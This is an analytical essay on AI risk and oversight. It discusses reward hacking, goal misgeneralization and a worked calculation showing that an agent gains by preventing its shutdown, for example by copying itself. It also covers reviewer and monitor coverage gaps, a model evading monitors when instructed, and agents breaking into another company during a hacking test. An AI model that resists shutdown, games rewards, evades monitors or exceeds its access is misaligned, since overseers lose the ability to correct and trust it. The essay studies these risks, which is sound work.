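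Caution has since become more routine. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. Two weeks later the company published a policy that relies on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI expects safety cases to slow its releases. OpenAI also says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

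Anthropic went further at the end of the month. It postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead of its competitors. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, so it is better evidence of restraint than the summer's pauses, which followed embarrassing failures. It also came less than two weeks after the company had raised $81 billion from new shareholders, who might have preferred it to hurry.

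Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. So Anthropic is willing to give up some of its lead but not to lose the race. It is still racing, but more cautiously than the race model would predict for a leader with a close rival.

None of these decisions reversed the trend toward more independent systems for ordinary users. Anthropic made running without approval the default for much of Claude Code in the same month that it described pausing some of its training. The restraint applied mainly to the most capable models, and a company can still use a model it withholds from the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of whom fear that executives will put profit before safety. Both companies are discussing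 whether to keep future models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

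## Why a capable independent system can do harm nobody intended

An independent agent may cause harm because a user orders it to or because it makes a mistake. The hazard premise also covers an agent that skillfully pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. That possibility begins with how developers reward agents in training.

### Rewarding a stand-in

A training algorithm needs a score, and nobody can write a formula for "what we actually want". Developers therefore reward something measurable that usually accompanies it, such as passing tests or winning a rater's approval. Training then strengthens any behavior that scores well, including cheating.

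*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts a 2017 case in which an agent in a simulated garden scored better the fewer dry tomato plants it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering the plants.

The agent can score higher with the bucket on than by watering. Suppose the garden has ten tomato plants, and the agent earns a point a minute for each one that doesn't look dry. Plants dry out while the agent is busy elsewhere, so diligent watering keeps about eight of them wet and earns 8 points a minute. With the bucket on, the agent sees no dry plants and earns 10. Early in training it acts more or less at random, so it eventually tries the bucket. Training then makes that behavior more likely, and the plants die from lack of water.

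The bucket earns the highest possible score, so nothing has malfunctioned. An agent not capable enough to find it would have kept watering, so more ability can make the result worse. If a supervisor sometimes lifts the bucket and cancels the points, cheating still earns more points on average than watering as long as the supervisor catches it less than 20 percent of the time. Training may also come to favor whatever kind of cheating the supervisor is worst at noticing.

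A system can learn the wrong aim even from a faultless score. Thorstad describes an agent whose developers trained it to open chests with keys. It also learned to collect keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Where keys are scarce, collecting every key is a good way to open chests, so an agent with either aim scores well. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

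### Why an agent might resist shutdown

An agent with a harmless aim can still have a reason to get in people's way. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of finishing a job if nobody interrupts it, and a 30 percent chance that somebody switches it off first. It scores 1 for finishing and 0 for failing. It can leave the switch alone, or it can prevent the shutdown, perhaps by starting a copy of itself on another machine, which lowers its score by 0.05.

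complying: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

preventing shutdown: 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85

An agent that chooses whichever action is most likely to get its job done will prevent its own shutdown, whether the job is curing a disease or sorting invoices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line that appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Money, passwords and computing power are useful to the agent because they also raise the chance of finishing almost any job.

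More generally, if *p* is the chance of finishing without interruption, *q* the chance of shutdown and *c* the cost of preventing it, prevention pays when

*c* < *p* × *q*

In the example, the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.27 to prevent shutdown. But if the chance of shutdown were only 5 percent, complying would score 0.855 and preventing shutdown would score 0.85, so the agent would leave the switch alone. Developers who tested it only under those conditions would see an obedient system.

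The calculation assumes an agent that has a fixed goal, plans far enough ahead to see a shutdown coming, and places no value on obedience. Many programs don't fit this description. For example, a spam filter that handles each message separately has no plan that a shutdown could interrupt.

The assumption about obedience looks like the easiest to change. The agent would comply if interfering with the switch carried an additional penalty of more than 0.22. But developers would have to instill that penalty through training, using some measure of interference, and the agent might learn to interfere in ways the measure doesn't detect.

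They could instead give the agent a bonus *v* whenever it is switched off. Complying would then be worth 0.63 + 0.3*v*, which exceeds 0.85 once *v* is above about 0.73. If *v* is above 0.9, however, the agent does best by switching itself off immediately. A bonus of 0.8 works for this job, but on a harder job with a 60 percent chance of success, the same bonus would make the agent switch itself off before starting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Nate Soares and his co-authors encountered this kind of problem in 2015. At best, Soares's team could make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

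### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed, known goal. In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for a human. It has three options:

- act immediately, bypassing the human
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or press the switch

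The robot's aim is to get the best result for the human, who knows what the action is worth.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits, and the human always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, for an expected value of 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. This depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence about the action. If it treated a shutdown as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting.

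But people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 40 percent. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, *e* has to be below 5 percent. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, a robot that favors acting will defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

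For the general case, they assume that the robot's beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with average *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is then

Δ = *σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*

*S* measures how sharply the human's willingness to let the robot proceed rises with the value of the action. *C* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive to the robot when it is more uncertain or the human is more discerning, and less attractive when the robot has a strong prior opinion.

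Developers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants defers more but accomplishes less. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who isn't perfectly rational. It finds that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, though that uncertainty may not be enough.

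The game also assumes that the robot already aims at what is best for the human and is only unsure what that is. Training on a stand-in score doesn't reliably produce such a robot. The gardener with the bucket on its head learns nothing about its own goal when somebody reaches for the switch, so it has no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. If it had others, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

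### Whether developers can see the problem coming

These dangers would be much smaller if developers could inspect a model and reliably tell what it is aiming at, but they can't yet. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that designers can usually work out fairly quickly why an airplane tends to pitch left in thin air, but that it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation for why a language model reliably answers "apple" where one might expect "banana".

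Byrnes was responding to Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. They point out that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Parents can only reward, punish and set an example, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. Developers can see and adjust every number in the network. They can run a test, reset the system's memory and repeat the test with one thing changed. Belrose and Pope also argue that training would remove a secret plot, because the parts of the network that maintain it could improve the training score more if they were used for something else.

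With this advantage, testing should catch many failures like the bucket before release. But *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* notes a huge gap between having a network's numerical values and understanding what goes on inside it. Tests also cover only some situations, and a capable system that can tell a test from real work might behave differently when tested.

The argument about plots shows only that training pushes against circuitry that does nothing for the score. But an unintended aim can contribute to the score, as when an agent works hard in training because good scores help it reach some other goal. Training then exerts little pressure to remove that aim. Byrnes observes that people can harbor a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He thinks this is partly because brains learn by a cruder method than the one developers use to train networks, so the comparison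 doesn't show that networks will also keep such aims.

Byrnes grants that much of Belrose and Pope's optimism is plausible for systems trained in much the same way as the language models they had in mind, but he expects powerful AI to learn more like a brain, by trial and error and while it works. Current agents have moved somewhat in that direction, since developers now also reward them for completing tasks. This makes the stand-in problem more important and weakens the analogy with well-raised children.

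He adds that even an easy method of control helps only if people use it, and that some people may build single-minded agents on purpose.

### Whether intelligence brings drives with it

LeCun has long thought that this reasoning projects human nature onto machines. In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because evolution gave them a survival instinct, and that AI has no such instinct because it never had to evolve. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same point about intelligence in general in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal itself comes from somewhere else.

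Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't come with goals of its own, but developers supply goals whenever they train an agent to finish jobs. An agent sorting invoices has a reason to avoid shutdown if being off would keep it from finishing. This requires no lust for power or survival instinct, and the agent would accept being shut down if that got the invoices sorted.

Pinker also calls scenarios in which an AI takes the goal people give it too literally "self-refuting". He argues that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would know to test it before giving it control, and that an AI clever enough to rewire human brains would understand what its makers had asked for.

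His second point conflicts with his own account of intelligence. If being smart is different from wanting something, then an agent can understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else. His first point is stronger, since companies do test their systems, but people can hand over control gradually. A user whose agent caused no trouble last month gives it a few more permissions this month, and each step seems reasonable given the last.

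### How much of a goal an agent needs

Grace treats the difference between a perfect maximizer and a system with looser aims as a matter of degree, because no real system can calculate the best action in every situation. An ordinary thermostat is barely goal-directed, while a system that built a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees would be close to a maximizer. She imagines a house-tidying robot between these extremes, made of a vast number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would tidy reliably without looking for new ways to get the house tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded.

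She also argues that buyers would often prefer the more limited system. Most employers would rather have staff who follow the rules than staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If maximizers cause damage, buyers have a commercial reason to avoid them. But she expects the market to settle on somewhat more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage will fall on outsiders.

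The tidying robot would have no reason to protect its off switch. But customers also pay for agents that can work for hours and get around obstacles on their own, which a fixed set of reflexes can't do. An agent that can treat a missing password as an obstacle can, in principle, treat a supervisor as one. How often it would do so depends on its training, and Grace is right that abstract arguments can't settle that. The stand-in problem applies to the tidying robot too. If its developers scored it on how tidy a room looked to a camera, it could acquire a reflex for pushing everything under the bed.

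Grace's points about time and effort are harder to answer. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the clock amassing money for better chess training. Grace would like some romance in her life, and controlling the universe might help with that, but it would take far too much effort to be worthwhile. The rule for shutdown gives the same result. Since *p* × *q* can never exceed 1, the agent will never give up more to protect a job than the job is worth. Copying a password may easily be worthwhile by that rule, but overthrowing a government to finish a spreadsheet would take far more than the spreadsheet is worth. Her objection therefore counts heavily against the idea that ordinary goals lead to world domination, at least until domination becomes easy, but only slightly against the idea that they lead to smaller acts of interference.

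### Useful power and catastrophic power

Thorstad makes a more systematic case against Carlsmith's argument. He notes that others have challenged its premises about possibility, disempowerment and catastrophe, and concentrates on the two in the middle, that alignment is difficult and that some misaligned systems will seek power. Both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. Thorstad finds three claims under that name, each stronger than the one before:

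1. Some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

He doesn't dispute the first claim, but denies that the second follows from it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The third claim is stronger still. Most people want some money, but few would rob for it and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world.

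The usual argument that capable systems are dangerous without reliable oversight has two premises. The first is that people will deploy misaligned agents, and the second is that these agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad accepts the first only in a weak sense, in which a system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would count as misaligned, though nobody would need to fear it. For the second to be true, the agents would have to be almost indifferent to human disempowerment, or value something else enough to accept it.

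Thorstad doubts that training will produce such systems. Russell once imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumors to run more trials. When Thorstad gave that plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also thinks broad training makes mistakes like the key collector's less likely. Grace suggests something similar by comparing values to faces. A person describing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on millions of photographs almost never does. Systems that learn human values from examples may likewise get nearly all of them right.

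This evidence weakens stories about machines that take every instruction literally, but it is less useful for predicting what an agent will do in the middle of a long task. A person can explain why cheating is wrong and cheat anyway. Similarly, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, although models of that generation could presumably have explained why they shouldn't.

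Thorstad then turns to attempts to prove that agents will seek power. The best known is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a small example, an agent can either shut down or go through a door and choose between outcomes A and B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to shutdown, A and B. In four of them the highest reward is behind the door, so most assignments favor staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a far more general version, in which most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards favor keeping options open.

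Thorstad has three objections:

- The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. An agent could do both in order to help people, so more argument is needed to reach human disempowerment.
- Developers could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. If Dreamland held eight states, one for each way of counting sheep, the highest reward would lie there in 80 percent of assignments. So either developers have an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.
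- An agent acts on the rewards it has, whatever would happen if somebody shuffled them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street, and the number of crimes he could commit against her instead doesn't make him any likelier to commit one.

Belrose and Pope make a related objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They dispute the argument that AI systems will probably scheme against people because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

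These objections to counting seem right. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so the proportion of imaginable goals that would be dangerous is weak evidence about the goals real systems will have. The shutdown calculation doesn't depend on counting, however, because it only concerns what would serve a single given goal. Thorstad's first objection also matters less for the hazard premise than for Carlsmith's conclusion, because an agent that prevents people from stopping it can do serious damage without disempowering anyone else. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment may arise and go undetected.

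### From a hazard to a catastrophe

A system can be dangerous with only ordinary misalignment and wide access. Imagine that a hospital gives an agent administrator rights to its network and rewards it for clearing a backlog of records. The agent finds that a monitoring program is slowing the database and turns it off. Because that program also carried alarms from the wards, a patient dies. This happens even though the agent had no plans beyond the backlog and the staff can disconnect it as soon as they understand what happened.

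In a catastrophe, people would be unable to stop the system even though they understood what was happening. The system would have to defeat or evade companies, police, armies and whatever AI systems were working for them. Carlsmith makes this step a separate premise. Bengio doesn't argue for it separately, because his definition of a potentially rogue AI already includes the ability to do catastrophic harm, so a critic can fairly ask where that ability comes from.

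Intelligence alone may not give a system much power. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in a rich country today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power comes from what other people have discovered and built, and from living in an economy that lets him use it. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann would also depend on what people allowed it to use. Its owners would probably keep the money it earned, and its opponents would have AI tools of their own. Pinker adds that a machine without human help would be "an impotent brain in a vat", since it couldn't build its own chips or power stations.

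The capable system in the basic argument could be many copies of an AI working together. Greenblatt estimated that computing power around 2030 would be equivalent to a million top researchers, about ten times the Manhattan Project's workforce. Grace agrees that the total amount of machine thinking matters, and guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. She asks how much of that thinking would go toward goals the owners never intended. If a million copies mostly do their assigned work, a few stray projects are a manageable nuisance. But far more copies might go wrong in the same way at once if they share a flaw from the same training.

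Even then, the outcome would depend on whether attack or defense is easier and on what governments had done beforehand. Byrnes leans toward pessimism. He thinks reasonable people can disagree, but he doesn't think a careful reader could put the chance of an eventual catastrophic takeover as low as 1 percent.

Grace also tests the argument by substituting corporations for AI. Corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual could, and have aims that differ from those of society at large. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed the world, and they haven't. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who may refuse orders or leak documents, and that they move slowly enough for regulators to follow. Grace answers that the argument then depends on those differences and has to state them. That is a fair demand on anyone predicting catastrophe. But the comparison is no reason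 to dismiss the hazards, because corporations can do great harm without overpowering humanity. In 1984, a gas leak at a company's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

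## Whether people can oversee systems faster than themselves

An agent with an unintended aim does little harm if somebody notices and stops it in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, doubted that people could always do this. He accepted that people might eventually understand anything their machines did, but thought they might not understand it until long after the machines had finished. A driver has the same problem if his car hits a wall before he can react.

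Wiener's main example was a checkers program from IBM that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He also imagined a bottle factory that a computer runs for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want.

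The programmer, Arthur Samuel, replied in *Science* that September. In an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from rare malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

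Samuel was right that we can explain what a machine does without supposing it has a will of its own. His "subsidiary intentions" are close to what later writers call instrumental goals. But his own work showed that programmers may be unable to foresee what a program will do, even when they supplied everything in it. He had reported that his program learned to outplay him in 8 or 10 hours, starting from a list of features of the game whose proper weights were "unknown and unspecified", and developers today specify even less.

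His reply also didn't address Wiener's main point, which was about speed. A machine that faithfully carries out a mistaken instruction is dangerous if it finishes before anyone notices the mistake.

Wiener's claim that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together is less well supported. So far, intelligence and obedience have sometimes improved together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized limits better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Astra's intended successor then did worse.

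Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, concluded that Wiener's fears had been "largely unjustified". That was fair for the computers of the time. But Samuel also noted that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because he expected computers to remain far simpler than brains, and had mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones. Anyone who relies on the limits of present machines could make the same mistake.

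### Four conditions

Wiener compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because his nerves don't report where his limbs are. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. For oversight to prevent a harmful action, four conditions have to hold:

1. Somebody, or a tool they have reason to trust, sees the action.
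2. They understand it well enough to recognize the harm.
3. They have time to intervene.
4. The intervention works.

If each condition holds 90 percent of the time when the earlier ones hold, oversight prevents the harm only about 66 percent of the time.

The number of agents mainly affects the first condition, because people can read only so much. Skill affects the second. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that he wouldn't know what was happening in an Amazon warehouse, but trusts that somebody has reasons for it. He expects AI systems to run more and more places that no human understands, and people to judge those systems by their results because they can't follow the decisions. Skill can also cause the fourth condition to fail, if a system foresees an intervention and prepares for it.

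Speed affects the third. AI Impacts makes the comparison with a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance it covers before the driver reacts, so that even perfect brakes may not be enough. For an agent, the requirement is

time to notice + time to judge + time to stop < time until the harm is done

OpenAI published some of these times in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were otherwise expected to pause the activity. Under these targets, the activity could continue for up to an hour after detection, and in that time a system with a speed-up factor of 50 could do more than a week of skilled work.

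In practice OpenAI has been faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of its agents' July break-in through the new system, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents got into the other company's systems. Agents working 60 times as fast would have reduced that margin to about half an hour. The test also favored the new system, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to the same break-in.

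### A thousand agents and twenty reviewers

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes one consequential action a minute, such as changing a customer's account. Twenty reviewers can each check two actions a minute, so together they see 40 out of every 1,000, or 4 percent. If they recognize 90 percent of the bad actions they see, their chance of catching any particular one is 0.04 × 0.9, or 3.6 percent. A single bad action therefore escapes about 96 percent of the time. The chance that twenty independent ones all escape is

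0.964²⁰ ≈ 0.48

or 48 percent.

Random checks like these are better at finding repeated mistakes than at preventing a single disastrous one. If agents make the same kind of mistake on 100 separate occasions, the chance that reviewers miss every instance is less than 3 percent, and the company can fix the problem once it knows. But reviewers will usually miss a mistake that does all its damage the first time.

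More careful reviewers would hardly help, because even perfect ones would see only 4 percent of the actions. To see everything, the company would need 500 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 2,100 employees working 40-hour weeks. If the agents became ten times as fast, it would need ten times as many. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen expects the same problem at AI companies, because the output of their research agents keeps growing while the amount that human researchers can read stays constant.

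The company can do much better by using a program to choose what the reviewers see. Suppose the program flags 4 percent of all actions, including 80 percent of the bad ones. The same twenty people would then catch 72 percent of bad actions instead of 3.6 percent.

But nearly all of the flags would be false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is bad, only about one flag in 500 is genuine, and each reviewer sees a bad action roughly once every four hours. Lermen argues that people who have just dismissed five false alarms are likely to press "OK" on the sixth alarm. After many shifts like this, reviewers would probably recognize fewer than the assumed 90 percent of the bad actions they see.

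### Why copies fail together

The 48 percent figure assumes that the twenty bad actions are independent, but copies of one model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the company checks every action, and reviewers miss 10 percent of mistakes. If the system makes twenty independent mistakes, the chance that reviewers miss them all is 0.1²⁰, which is effectively zero. But if the system makes the same mistake twenty times, and the 10 percent that reviewers miss are of a kind they never recognize, the chance of missing all twenty is 10 percent. It would still be 10 percent if the system made that mistake a thousand times.

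Copies that share a flaw can also fail at the same moment, which can make the failure easier to notice but harder to stop. If a corrupted data feed leads all 1,000 agents to take the same bad action within a minute, the reviewers will see 40 of those actions and very likely realize something is wrong. By then the other 960 will have taken effect.

The obvious remedy is to have machines do the reviewing. AI Impacts lists this among the objections to its own argument from speed, since AI will probably also help people detect and respond to problems faster. Automated review can handle the volume described above, because a program can read all 1,000 actions every minute. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, which is affordable at least for a large developer.

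Christiano expects AI systems to eventually do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, even if things go well. People would then have to trust the monitors, so it again matters whether the systems make independent errors. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of bad actions will together miss 1 percent if their errors are unrelated, but they may still miss close to 10 percent if one is a copy of the other. A monitor built from the same model as the agents could also miss an agent's mistake because it has the same blind spot that caused it.

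Christiano also considers it unclear whether penalizing what the monitors find would teach a system to behave well or only to avoid getting caught.

### What happened in fast markets

For decades, trading firms have used programs that act faster than any supervisor can. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an investment company's program began selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. The program set its pace by the market's trading volume, without regard to price. High-speed firms bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones average was down nearly 1,000 points for the day, or about 9 percent. It lost and regained most of that within half an hour.

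Traders could see prices falling but didn't understand why, and U.S. regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall in futures prices by pausing trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

The second and fourth conditions failed at Knight Capital in 2012. Technicians had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, customer orders set off an obsolete routine that kept trading because it did not register that it had already filled them. The firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alarms. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new software from the other seven servers, and the obsolete routine then ran on those too. The machines did only what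 people had told them to do, as Samuel would have pointed out, but in 45 minutes they turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

After the 2010 crash, regulators and exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, which pause trading when a price moves too far too quickly. They also tightened the rules for stopping the whole market, which now closes for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent during most of the trading day. This rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. People set the threshold in advance, when they have time to think, and a machine enforces it immediately, so nobody has to understand the cause before the pause begins. Pauses can also create problems, as on August 24, 2015, when nearly 1,300 of them made it harder for traders to work out what many funds were worth.

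Circuit breakers are the best evidence that people can govern machines much faster than themselves, but they work partly because trading is unusually easy to interrupt. A price is a single number that everyone can see, and every order has to pass through an exchange that can refuse it. A short pause does little damage, and exchanges can cancel trades afterwards, as they did with more than 20,000 in 2010. An agent that administers a hospital's computers can do harm that doesn't show up in any single number, and if it leaks a medical record, nobody can make that record private again.

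Some of agents' work is closer to trading. A bank can cap the payments an agent makes in an hour, whatever the reason for them. Claude Code's rule of returning to human approval after three blocked actions in a row works somewhat like a circuit breaker. Such limits work best against harms their designers thought to measure. They are less reliable against an agent that tries to get around them, which the selling program of 2010 could not do.

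### When a method counts as known

A known method of control needs evidence that it works, and aviation sets a demanding standard for such evidence. Regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they don't allow a design in which a single fault could cause such a failure.

No manufacturer can demonstrate a failure rate below one in a billion per hour just by flying. As a rule of thumb, *n* hours without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below 3/*n* per hour. The demonstration would therefore take three billion hours, or over 300 years of nonstop flying by a thousand aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts, calculate how failures could combine, and show that the backup systems won't all fail from one cause. Nuclear regulators ask for similar calculations about accidents that could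 damage a reactor's core.

Even this process can go wrong. In its safety analysis of the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within a few seconds if an automatic control system wrongly pushed the nose down. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

AI developers have nothing comparable to an airliner's parts list, so they depend much more on testing the whole system. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with no flags at all, developers could conclude from the rule of thumb only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 18,000 tasks. At that rate, a thousand agents each doing 18 tasks a day would produce about one serious failure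 a day. The estimate would hold only if the real work resembled the test.

The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Developers check for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Astra has more control over that text than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

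Those tests make the drop in flags harder to interpret. If a monitor used to catch 80 percent of serious misbehavior and now catches 40 percent, the number of flags will halve even if the behavior hasn't changed. However, the tests don't show that Astra evades monitors unprompted, and OpenAI's other tests support its claim that the model is better aligned.

Fortune (2026) also reports that some of Astra's reasoning is no longer in ordinary language, because OpenAI adopted a more efficient design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained that the first report of this had caused undue alarm, and said there were limits on how far the design went. But competitors will want the same gain in efficiency.

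Testing before release has a related weakness. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described new kinds of failure that its staff found while using a long-running model, all of which its tests before deployment had missed. It paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. This is a sensible way to improve, but it works only if people can recover from the first failure.

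A safety case puts the burden of proof on a system's operator, who has to explain why the system is safe enough instead of waiting for a critic to find a flaw. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. Britain, for example, has required them of offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

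In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

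OpenAI wrote in its November 2026 policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depended heavily on restricting what its models can access. Its safety determinations may go to an internal advisory group and a committee of its own foundation's board, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince an outside regulator.

Evidence about AI systems also goes out of date quickly. An airliner's basic design may stay in service for decades, whereas OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra a month or so after GPT-6 Astra. If AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, this problem will get worse. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI has warned that without enough safeguards, such systems could advance faster than people can understand or supervise them.

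Developers can reasonably claim to have known methods for overseeing some present agents that have narrow permissions and whose mistakes people can see and undo. In its own statements, OpenAI doesn't claim as much for the most capable models. Zvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, isn't sure OpenAI's proposals for safety cases would be enough, but thinks carrying them out in full would be a very large improvement. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

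OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. It wants the first threshold to concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't yet specify where that threshold would lie or how a company would show it had met it.

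## What happened when AI agents exceeded their limits

The hazard premise is about capable agents that nobody can reliably control, so cases where controls failed are the most direct evidence for or against it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed such a case. All three began as tests of how well AI systems can hack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

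In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one specified flaw to attack an assigned program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other approach. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. It had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the agents' full ability.

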